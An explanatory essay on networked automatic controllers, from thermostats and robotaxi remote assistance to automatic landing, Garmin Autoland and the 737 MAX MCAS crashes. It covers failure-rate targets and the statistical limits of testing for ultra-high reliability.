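# Networked automatic control of aircraft, cars, household appliances and medical diagnosis: reliability and human oversight

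## What a networked controller is and what has been claimed for it

A networked controller is a machine that senses, decides and acts by itself but depends on a communication network for commands, data, updates or human help. Robotaxis and internet-connected heating systems are clear examples; an airliner's autopilot and the software that reads hospital scans fit the definition more loosely. For decades, engineers, futurists and companies have claimed that automatic controllers do such work as well as human experts, or better. The claim matters most for critical functions, which are tasks whose failure can kill or injure people or stop an essential service. Flying and driving are critical functions. Heating a home usually isn't, but it can become one in cold weather if the occupant is frail.

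### The control loop

All these machines are built around a control loop. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, explains the loop with the usual example, a household thermostat. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the temperature the occupant has chosen, called the setpoint. If the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve and lights the furnace. The furnace is the actuator, the part that changes something in the world. Heat now enters the house faster than it leaks out through the walls and roof. When the room is slightly warmer than the setpoint, the controller shuts the furnace off. The room then cools to a little below the setpoint, and the cycle starts again.

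Sending the measurement back to the controller is called feedback, and it makes the loop closed. A furnace on a timer, with no thermometer, is an open loop because it follows its settings whatever the room's temperature. Closed loops are much older than computers. According to *Historical Introduction*, a textbook chapter on the origins of the field, Jean-Simon Bonnemain patented a temperature regulator in 1783, built around a metal rod that flexed as it warmed, and used it for hot-water central heating.

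A second example from the engineering textbook, a car's cruise control, shows how much feedback can reduce the effect of a disturbance. In this simplified car, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade takes away 5 mph. If the throttle stays fixed at the setting for 65 mph, the car slows to 60 on the hill. If a controller instead reads the speedometer and opens the throttle by ten degrees for every mile per hour of shortfall, the effect of the hill shrinks by a factor of 101, to about a twentieth of a mile per hour. The controller needs no information about the hill to do this.

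The controller does need the speedometer reading. If a broken connection made that signal fall to zero, for example, the same formula would call for 650 degrees of throttle, which in a real car means wide open. A good closed loop can become dangerous if the measurement disappears and nobody has designed for that.

Measurements can also be misleading when every part works. A thermostat in a living room with a lit fireplace will hold that room at 68°F and leave someone in the study cold. This problem would not show up in a count of broken parts.

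### Where the network comes in

NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* that real systems often nest their loops, with one loop setting the target for another and cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. A network can be used at any layer. How serious a lost connection is depends on the layer, so it helps to name the main possibilities separately.

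In a remote loop, the machine sends measurements to a distant server, which works out the command and sends it back. The machine then depends on the connection as much as on its own parts, and any delay in the connection delays the control response. In an assisted loop, the machine controls itself with its own sensors, computer and actuators, but takes in data or human advice from outside. In a self-contained loop, the network only delivers updates and carries away records, so the machine can do its whole task with the link down.

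| Machine | Where the control decision happens | What arrives or leaves by network or radio | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner's automatic landing | On board, in the autopilot | A radio signal that marks the landing path | Assisted loop |
| Robotaxi | On board | Requests to remote staff, and their answers | Assisted loop |
| Cloud-run heater | Wholly or partly on a distant server | Temperature readings out, schedules or switching commands back | Remote loop |
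| Hospital image reader | On a hospital computer, or at a supplier's data centre | Images, results, software updates | Self-contained in the hospital, remote at the supplier |

Two of these rows fit the term "networked controller" poorly. Automatic landing is barely networked, because the autopilot follows a radio signal from the Instrument Landing System by moving the aircraft's control surfaces, and no distant computer flies the plane. The image reader has no actuator. It flags a scan and a doctor acts on the flag, which is close to what NIST describes as a monitoring system, where sensor values go to a person who analyzes them and closes the control loop.

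The robotaxi row also covers systems that differ from one another. Waymo is the largest of the companies discussed here, by its own fleet figures. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) describes how the car's driving software starts an exchange by sending a specific request to a remote assistant, a person who answers the car's questions but does not steer it. The software can use or reject the answer. Waymo (2024) had explained that an assistant may even propose a path, but the car may still stop if its software rates stopping as safest.

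Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla's can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven American companies. While they are driving, the control loop runs through the network and a human being, which changes how the car depends on the network. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can only advise and cannot drive remotely. Waymo's arrangement is similar, except that some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane. According to the company's letter, quoted in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), this has happened only in training. A buyer therefore has to classify the particular product and each of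 its modes, because the label "robotaxi" reveals very little about how a car is controlled.

A product can also change from one kind to another during its life, and systems of the same brand can differ considerably. According to *What happens when the internet connection is temporarily lost?*, a help page from the heating-control maker tado°, the owner of a disconnected system can still set the heating on the device but not from the phone app. Some of the company's thermostats now store the heating schedule locally and keep to it offline, depending on region and hardware version, and the company is still rolling the feature out. tado°'s *How does Offline Smart Schedule work for V3+ devices?* limits the feature to devices that also measure the room's temperature. Some installations also depend on a network inside the house. Where a wireless sensor and a wireless receiver are separate boxes,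 they communicate through a third, the Internet Bridge, and if the bridge has no power, the owner can only work the receiver by hand.

Engineers blend the kinds on purpose as well. One proposal for an artificial hand, in *Enabling Next-Generation Cloud-Connected Bionic Limbs Through 5G Connectivity* (2025), would use powerful remote computing to control individual fingers while the connection holds, and a simpler controller in the limb, good only for whole-hand grasps, when it drops. The tests in *Optimal Control Selection over the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2025) went further and gave a machine that had to avoid obstacles three sources of commands: a cloud server, a computer nearby and its own controller. The machine stored incoming sequences of future commands for later use. With an 80% chance of losing each message from the two outside computers, it was nevertheless following a sequence from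 the cloud 83% of the time, mostly out of storage, while its own controller supplied 2% of the commands. I find this the most instructive number of the lot

, because it means a link can fail most of the time and still leave a distant server in charge.

Networked control consists of many separate fleets and products, with no single global controller for planes, cars and home heating. Many of these fleets and products share software, servers and suppliers, so a cloud outage, an unsafe update or a stolen password can change how distant physical machines behave, sometimes many at once. Control is also divided within individual systems. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* that practical designs spread the work over cloud servers, regional computers and the machine itself, and that fast safety-critical loops usually stay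 local.

### The history of the claim

Early hopes were for computers to work with people more than to replace them. In 1960 the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would soon work so closely that together they would think as no brain ever had. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022) quotes him as someone who saw the future clearly, but describes the optimism of the period as premature.

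In an interview that Daily Kos reposted in February 2008, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the stronger claim that hundreds of examples of "narrow AI" were already in use, performing specific tasks "at human levels and generally beyond". His list included software that flies and lands airplanes, guides weapons, and diagnoses electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and images of blood cells. These claims are easier to check than his forecasts because they were about the present.

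Kurzweil had a point about landing. The 2017 textbook chapter on feedback control describes automatic landing as routine in airliners, including the flare, when the nose is raised just before touchdown. The chapter describes driverless cars as still under development. By February 2026, Waymo was reporting a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, more than four million miles and 400,000 rides a week. The companies that answered Senator Markey that year went further than Kurzweil had, telling the senator's office that their systems could perform every driving task safely without remote help.

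These statements combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the machine handles an ordinary landing, junction or heart trace about as well as an expert. Kurzweil's list is almost entirely about this kind of skill. Comparing the machine with experts on a decent sample of cases can test this claim.

Calling a machine reliable means claiming that it rarely fails over millions of uses, including unusual ones. In a hypothetical case where a dangerous error occurs once in 100,000 rides, a tester who took 1,000 rides would have a 99% chance of seeing no errors, but a fleet giving 400,000 rides a week would produce about four a week. A system could show expert-level skill on a test set whether its error rate was this high or a thousand times lower.

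The hardest claim to support is safety without a person, and the companies have provided little evidence for it. All seven use remote assistants, and all seven refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often. Waymo's published figures give a rough upper limit on how much help its cars receive. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 400,000 rides a week, or nearly 2,400 an hour, so even without breaks they could give each ride less than two minutes of attention on average. They therefore can't be driving the whole fleet, but they could still be helping briefly at the moments that matter most.

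In one such moment, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to a federal investigation cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office is campaigning for regulation and interprets the case in that light, and one incident cannot show how often such errors happen. But it counts against every company's assurance that its car would ignore dangerous advice. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged together, by whether the combination is acceptably safe. This seems right, and it applies well beyond cars. If a person helps keep a system safe, the safety record of the two together is not evidence of how safe the machine would be alone.

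### Levels of automation and the order of judgement

Engineers describe automation in levels, according to what the machine does and what a person does. At the lowest level a person does everything, which control engineers call manual control. At successively higher levels, the machine measures and a person acts, then the machine acts while a person watches, and finally the machine does the whole task within stated operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, traffic or patients for which a regulator or maker has cleared it. For cars, the standards body SAE International numbers the levels from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise constantly, as with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" in privately owned cars. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver within its operating conditions, and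 a level 5 car would need none anywhere. The levels describe how the work is divided, not how well the system does it. Full automation is not always the goal, and NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, while noting that people may be too slow or too inconsistent for some control tasks.

A regulator, hospital, city or buyer judging a real system needs to start by setting a tolerable failure rate, as a number of dangerous failures per flight hour, mile or patient examined. Without that number, a claim such as "as good as an expert" can't be tested against the system's record in the field. The next step is to look for shared faults, single causes that would make many units, or a unit and its backup, fail together, because a good average can hide them. Then comes the fallback, which is what the system does when it can no longer do its task, such as stopping,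 landing or handing over to a person. The human role has to be considered after the fallback, which determines how many seconds a supervisor has and what they can still do in that time. Only a test with real supervisors can show whether the time is enough. Approval comes last, for a stated version under stated conditions, and the process starts again when the software changes.

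## How often it may fail, and what testing can show

Engineers set a lower tolerable failure rate for worse outcomes. A heating system can leave a healthy household cold for an evening every few years without being considered unsafe, but a flight-control computer failure that brings down an aircraft must be much rarer. The most commonly quoted limit for civil airliners is less than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, take this figure from a US Federal Aviation Administration circular and note that it excludes software faults.

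A target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, is less strict for a fleet than it seems for one machine. A thousand aircraft in service for 30 years fly roughly 100 million hours in total, so at the target rate the chance of at least one such failure is about one in ten. The target also applies to each critical system separately. If each aircraft had a hundred of them (an illustrative number), about ten catastrophic failures would be expected across the fleet over the same period.

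Some systems' reliability is better measured per use than per hour. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years and then have to work once, so engineers give it a probability of failure per demand. Littlewood and Strigini suggest counting flight-control failures per flight, because the controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level covers a range of failure rates ten times lower than the level before it, up to SIL 4, and has its own recommended development practices. Following the SIL 4 practices doesn't measure a system's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still hadn't agreed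 on what the practices prove. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4 but states elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Automatic driving is usually compared with the record of human drivers. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). At an average speed of 25 mph, the 2025 figure works out to one death in about 3.6 million hours of driving, a rate about 275 times the airliner figure. The road figure counts all deaths, while the airliner figure counts failures of a single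 aircraft system, but the gap still gives an idea of how much harder the aircraft target is to test.

### Which errors, and whose record

A claim that an automatic system is "as good as an expert" nearly always refers to its average performance, and severe errors are too rare to change an average much. According to *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation research institute (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), American drivers had about 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automatic car that halved the crashes to 95 but doubled the deaths to 2.18 would be twice as good as a human driver if judged only on crashes.

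The same thing can happen in a hospital. Suppose two readers of scans each make five mistakes per hundred patients, one on faint, ambiguous spots and the other on large tumours. Besides having the same error rate, they could have the same sensitivity (the share of sick people a test flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A regulator concerned about errors on large tumours has to set a separate limit for them.

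The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used, since the American average includes drunk ones. Of the 39,254 people who died on US roads in 2024, 11,904 died in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, according to NHTSA figures in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026). Leaving those deaths out would cut that year's death rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 per 100 million miles. This is a rough estimate for sober driving, and somewhat too low, because the calculation still includes the impaired drivers' miles. Drivers who are alert as well as sober would presumably do better than sober drivers in general, but these figures can't show by how much.

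Death rates vary even more by place. NHTSA estimates 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts for the first quarter of 2026 and 1.60 in Mississippi. A robotaxi that worked only in Boston and matched the national average of 0.99 would be about twice as deadly as the traffic around it. The national benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994, 1.09 in 2013 and 1.38 in 2021.

The fairest comparison is probably with whatever the machine replaces. If a robotaxi mostly replaces taxi rides, it should be compared with a sober working driver in the same city, since the national average is too lenient. Software that reads scans as well as a general doctor could improve diagnosis in a clinic with no specialist but worsen it in a specialist hospital. Sometimes the human standard is low enough to make the task easier. Littlewood and Strigini thought a moderately dependable surgical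 robot would often reduce risk because the human activity it replaces is itself quite prone to failure. A regulator should name the comparison before seeing the results, since a company that picks it afterwards can usually find one that makes its product look good.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a machine's true failure rate is p per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). So if the true rate were p or worse, a clean run of n miles would have had a probability of at most e^(−pn). A tester who wants confidence C that the rate is below p needs that probability to be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

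n = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence, the amount of failure-free testing needed is about three divided by the target failure rate, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the same rule in reverse, with n failure-free trials supporting an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate.

For road deaths at the 2013 rate, p is 1.09 per 100 million miles, and n comes to about 275 million miles without a single death. Kalra and Paddock imagine 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, which would take about 12.5 years. The answer changes with the benchmark:

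| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, first quarter of 2026 | 1.60 | 187 million |
| US average, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US average, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| US, 2024, leaving out deaths involving an impaired driver | about 0.83 | about 361 million |
| Massachusetts, first quarter of 2026 | 0.49 | 611 million |

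For the airliner target, p is one in a billion hours, so n is about 3 billion hours. A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 identical aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 30 million hours a year. It would need 100 years to reach 3 billion hours, and the design would be obsolete long before then.

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test miles resemble the miles the machine will drive in service, and that the machine doesn't change. It also assumes no failures during the test. A single death raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the 2013 benchmark would require 435 million test miles.

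### Three papers on the limits of testing

Real fleets do have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence. That precision requires about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

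Showing that cars are better than people takes longer still if the improvement is modest. Let h be the human death rate and a the lower rate of the automatic cars. The distance needed is roughly

n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

where 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of calling the cars safer when they aren't, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With cars 20% safer than people, n is about 11 billion miles. With cars 5% safer, the gap h − a is a quarter as wide, and n rises to 215 billion. Injuries are more common, so a 20% improvement there would show up after 161 million miles. The report concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

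Part of this argument is out of date. The 100 cars in its example were more than any company had at the time. At four million miles a week, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years, and all of that driving would happen after the public had started using the cars. A car with half the human death rate would need fewer miles, between one and two billion.

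That range is wide because the formula above relies on a bell curve, which describes small counts badly. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the calculations from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for this reason and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism is fair for the figures in the billions, but it doesn't apply to the 275 million, which is calculated from the probability of having no fatal crashes, without a bell curve.

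More than 20 years earlier, Butler and Finelli at NASA had made a similar argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, ten times stricter than one in a billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. With ten copies, about as many as they thought anyone could afford, it would take 114,000 years.

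Testers fix bugs as they go, so a program should be much more reliable at the end of testing than its average record suggests. Butler and Finelli examined this using data from an experiment on six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as the programmers removed bugs. But flight software that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about three in a million billion per input. If the trend continued, reaching that level would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take some 340,000 years. For the quickest of the six programs, the figure was 45,000 years.

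They found an exception for slow systems that a tester can run quickly. If a machine handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Flight control runs far too fast to qualify, but software that reads scans might, since a developer can replay stored images far faster than patients arrive. The supply of images whose correct diagnosis is known would then limit testing, especially for rare diseases.

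Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging improves a program less and less as it continues. Testers find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rare and removing each one helps only slightly. After 40 failures in the command-and-control system they examined, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure; after 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

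Their other main result is that a tester who has no prior opinion about a program, and has seen it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running another t hours. After a thousand hours without a failure, the tester should give the program an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. The tester would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

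These results explain the brackets around the airliner target. The aviation industry's guidelines for certifying software contain no failure rate because the committee behind them concluded that no available method could establish one with enough confidence. The guidelines call for good development practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini described this approach as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. Some readers called that a caricature. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend the guidelines, reasoning that regulators were right not to ask for a number nobody can demonstrate.

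That defence is limited, because being unable to measure a failure rate isn't evidence that the rate is low, and a good record in service, where one exists, comes too late to help decide whether to deploy. These papers don't set one numerical limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people kept attributing such a limit to them, when they had meant that it depends on the system and on the evidence someone can collect about it. For example, a few lines of code in a reactor protection system differ greatly from a national air traffic control network.

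### Ways around the limit

One alternative is to count milder events, which happen often enough to measure. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human benchmarks after 7.14 million miles without a human driver, using measures such as crashes with any reported injury. At the 2013 death rate for human driving, that distance would produce about 0.08 deaths, so a record of zero deaths would have provided almost no evidence about the cars' safety.

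Injury rates can be used to estimate death rates if the ratio between them stays roughly the same. For human drivers in 2013, there were about 70 reported injuries per death. An automatic car could have a different ratio, for instance if it avoided nearly all low-speed collisions but occasionally failed to recognise a pedestrian at high speed. Milder accidents can provide good early evidence that a system is unsafe, but using them to show that its death rate is low requires a separate argument that mild and fatal accidents have the same causes.

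Simulation addresses the shortage of test miles. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. It can still be doubted whether the simulator feeds the software realistic inputs, and whether the "oracle", the part that marks each output right or wrong, marks it correctly. A billion simulated miles without a certain kind of roadworks provide no evidence of how the software would handle those roadworks. Developers can't just list everything that might occur, because, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) points out, descriptions of a system's operating conditions are always approximations.

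Others would combine the test record with what engineers already know, such as a developer's success with earlier products. Bayesian statistics does this by starting from a stated degree of belief and adjusting it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini favour the approach but found that it helps less than people hope. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and there is no other information, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next system misses its target. A much stronger initial belief would improve the figure, but a tester with 1,000 hours of testing who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours essentially has to believe, before the test begins, that the system will run that long without failing.

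The most promising way round the limit is to make the part that needs an extremely low failure rate very small. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a simple program, which testing cannot do. But the proof applies to a formal description, which may leave out something about the real world. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that no practical problem was yet small and well understood enough for proof to give near-complete assurance. By 2011 the tools had improved, but nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

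In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should limit the number of interacting parts from the start, so that proof and reliability analysis remain manageable. Around 1991, British nuclear guidelines barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any system that had to be more reliable than that would need separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

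The division makes a heater easier to test. Suppose, for illustration, that the networked controller lets the heater overheat dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and a simple cut-out switch fails to trip once in 10,000 demands. If these failures are independent, the home overheats once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by running the whole heater would take about 300 million hours without a failure. Testing the parts separately takes about 30,000 failure-free hours for the controller and 30,000 successful trips for the switch, which a manufacturer can manage.

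That calculation assumes that failures are independent, which testing is poor at establishing. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program. Across a million inputs, several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, apparently because inputs that are difficult for one programmer are difficult for others. A switch that works by a different physical principle from the controller is more likely to fail independently of it than a second program is, but the case for trusting the switch depends on an engineering argument about how each part can fail rather than on test results.

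### What an update does to the evidence

A software update undermines the assumption that the machine stays the same. Strictly speaking, test evidence applies only to the version tested. Tan makes a similar point about statistical guarantees for AI outputs, which depend on the configuration tested.

Even an update that fixes a known bug can make a system less safe, because the fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make things. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without trouble. In some large, old programs, fixes had become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

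If a fleet drives four million miles a week and, as an illustrative assumption, receives new driving software every month, each version covers about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on a version's death rate, based on its record alone, is about 17 per 100 million miles, some 16 times the 2013 human rate. A company can claim 275 million miles of evidence only by combining the records of about 16 different versions.

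Miles driven with earlier versions of the software can sometimes be added to the current version's record. They count almost in full if an update changes the voice that greets passengers and the code for that voice can't affect the driving, but much less if it replaces the part that recognises pedestrians. Most updates fall in between, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so how much of the old record to keep is a matter of judgement. A buyer should at least ask for the miles and failures of each version, a list of what changed, and the developer's reasons for still relying on the earlier evidence.

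## Checking the claim for aircraft

Airliners have landed automatically in fog since the 1960s, so "flies and lands airplanes" has a longer record than most items on Kurzweil's 2008 list. But these landings also depend on equipment at the airport and on the crew.

### An automatic landing, step by step

The crew start preparing for an automatic landing long before they reach the runway. They check that the runway, the aircraft and their training all qualify for one in that day's weather, tune in the runway's Instrument Landing System and arm the autopilot's approach mode. The tower keeps vehicles and taxiing aircraft away from the system's antennas, because a large metal object nearby can bend the signal.

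One antenna, beyond the far end of the runway, sends out two overlapping beams that carry different tones. An aircraft lined up with the runway receives both tones at equal strength. If it drifts to one side, one tone becomes stronger, and the autopilot banks the aircraft until the difference returns to zero. This is the same feedback loop as the thermostat's, with a setpoint of zero. A second antenna, beside the runway, provides vertical guidance in the same way, along a slope of about three degrees. An aircraft following that slope at 140 knots descends about 12 feet per second.

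A fault close to the ground leaves the crew very little time, so more than one autopilot calculates the commands and the system compares the results. If there are only two and they disagree, the system cannot determine which is wrong, so both disconnect and the crew climb away or, if they can see the runway, land by hand. With three autopilots, the two that agree can outvote a faulty one and complete the landing. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can finish its task safely after a fault. Some aircraft achieve this with two autopilots that each contain their own checking computer. These comparisons can detect a faulty autopilot but not a distorted radio beam, because all the autopilots would follow it.

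At roughly 50 feet, the autopilot stops following the slope and begins the flare, because staying on the slope would end in a very hard landing. It now relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height from an echo off the ground. The nose comes up, the throttles close, and the wheels touch down at a descent rate of two or three feet per second. In a crosswind, the autopilot also turns the nose into line with the runway. During the rollout, it follows the horizontal beam along the centreline while automatic brakes slow the aircraft.

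The crew lower the flaps and landing gear, select reverse thrust and steer off the runway after landing. Throughout the approach they watch for a reason to abandon it. Automatic landing with a crew supervising does better than any expert in thick fog, since no pilot can land by eye without seeing the runway. It often does worse in strong wind, and many airliners have a lower crosswind limit for automatic landings than for manual ones, so pilots usually land the aircraft themselves on gusty days.

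### An emergency landing without a pilot

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells a system that can land a small aircraft if its pilot collapses. Walsh's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) explains that a passenger can start it with a button, and that it starts automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then picks an airport and plans a route around high ground and bad weather. A loss of cabin pressure can also trigger it, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025).

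| | Airliner's automatic landing | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Routine, mainly in poor visibility | Emergencies |
| Choice of airport | Crew | System |
| Guidance to the runway | Radio beams from the ground | Satellite navigation, which interference can disrupt |
| Contact with air traffic control | Crew | Synthetic voice on the radio |
| Flaps and landing gear | Crew | System |
| After touchdown | Automatic braking, then the crew taxi clear | Automatic braking to a stop, then engine shutdown |
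| If the system fails | Crew take over | A pilot takes over, if one is able to |

*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) cites Garmin as saying that Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told AIN that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically and steered the aircraft toward Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

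*King Air autolands in Colorado*, published by AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reconstructs the rest from radio recordings and tracking data. A computer-generated voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft descended in circles a few miles from the runway. The tower got no reply from anyone on board, cleared the aircraft to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. About 36 minutes after take-off, the King Air landed and stopped on the runway, and two people walked off unhurt.

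The message about incapacitation was automatic and wrong. According to the operator, both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on because they faced cloud, mountains, ice and an unexplained loss of pressure. The operator said they watched it throughout and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. It described the emergency functions as "binary (all-or-nothing)", which helps explain why the crew didn't take back part of the work. A pilot flying nearby told AIN that he had heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, but the tower's recording contains no human voice from the aircraft. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had opened an investigation.

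### What one success proves

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland, and one real-world activation had been recorded (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). That activation succeeded, but one success in one attempt is very weak evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, it shows only that the success rate is at least 5%, because a system with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. After n successes in n attempts, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/n), which gives 74% after ten landings, 95% after 59 and 99% after 299. Aircraft on which Autoland has never been activated don't raise this limit, because they add no attempts.

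The Colorado landing was also easier than the case most buyers have in mind, in which a passenger is alone with an unconscious pilot. Two qualified pilots were at the controls, so they deserve part of the credit for its success.

The fleet can provide better evidence about the opposite failure, an unwanted activation. For example, if 2,500 aircraft each flew 200 hours in a year without one, the rule of three from the previous section would give an upper bound of about one per 167,000 hours. This evidence is weakened by incomplete reporting, because a pilot who cancels a false activation after a few seconds may never mention it.

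Judging Autoland fairly also means considering what would happen without it. In October 2024, a passenger with no pilot certificate landed a smaller King Air in Bakersfield, California, after the 78-year-old pilot's heart stopped. Air traffic control guided the passenger down, according to the accident report described in AIN's *NTSB* (2026). This too is a single success, so it doesn't show how most passengers would manage. But they would presumably do much worse than a trained pilot, so an emergency system has a fairly low standard to meet.

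Regulators approved Autoland without waiting for real emergencies. They can use several other kinds of evidence to certify an automatic landing system. Engineers simulate many thousands of landings with varied winds, weights and sensor errors, then fly a smaller number to check that the simulator predicts real landings correctly. US guidance for airliners limits the chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway to one in a million. Showing this with real landings alone would take about three million of them, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation. Engineers also work through what happens when each part fails, and auditors check how the developers wrote and tested the software. All of this evidence depends on assumptions about sensors and people.

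### How the 737 MAX failed

The Boeing 737 MAX was also certified, and two of them crashed within five months. Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward on an old design, and at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) they tended to push the nose up. To make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when that angle became too high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

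On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain raised it again with the trim switches on his control column. Each time he released them, the software resumed after five seconds. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

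On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. After the first crash, Boeing had told pilots to cut the electric power to the tail trim, and this crew did so. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

In both accidents, MCAS worked as Boeing had specified. It relied on one sensor and did not compare the reading with that of a second sensor on the aircraft. It could also repeat its command without limit, each time starting from where the last command had left the tail. Pilots could manage a single command, but the combined effect of several in a row could be too strong to counter by pulling on the column. Every MAX had the same weakness, just as one software problem affected a whole fleet in Airbus's A320 recall of 2025.

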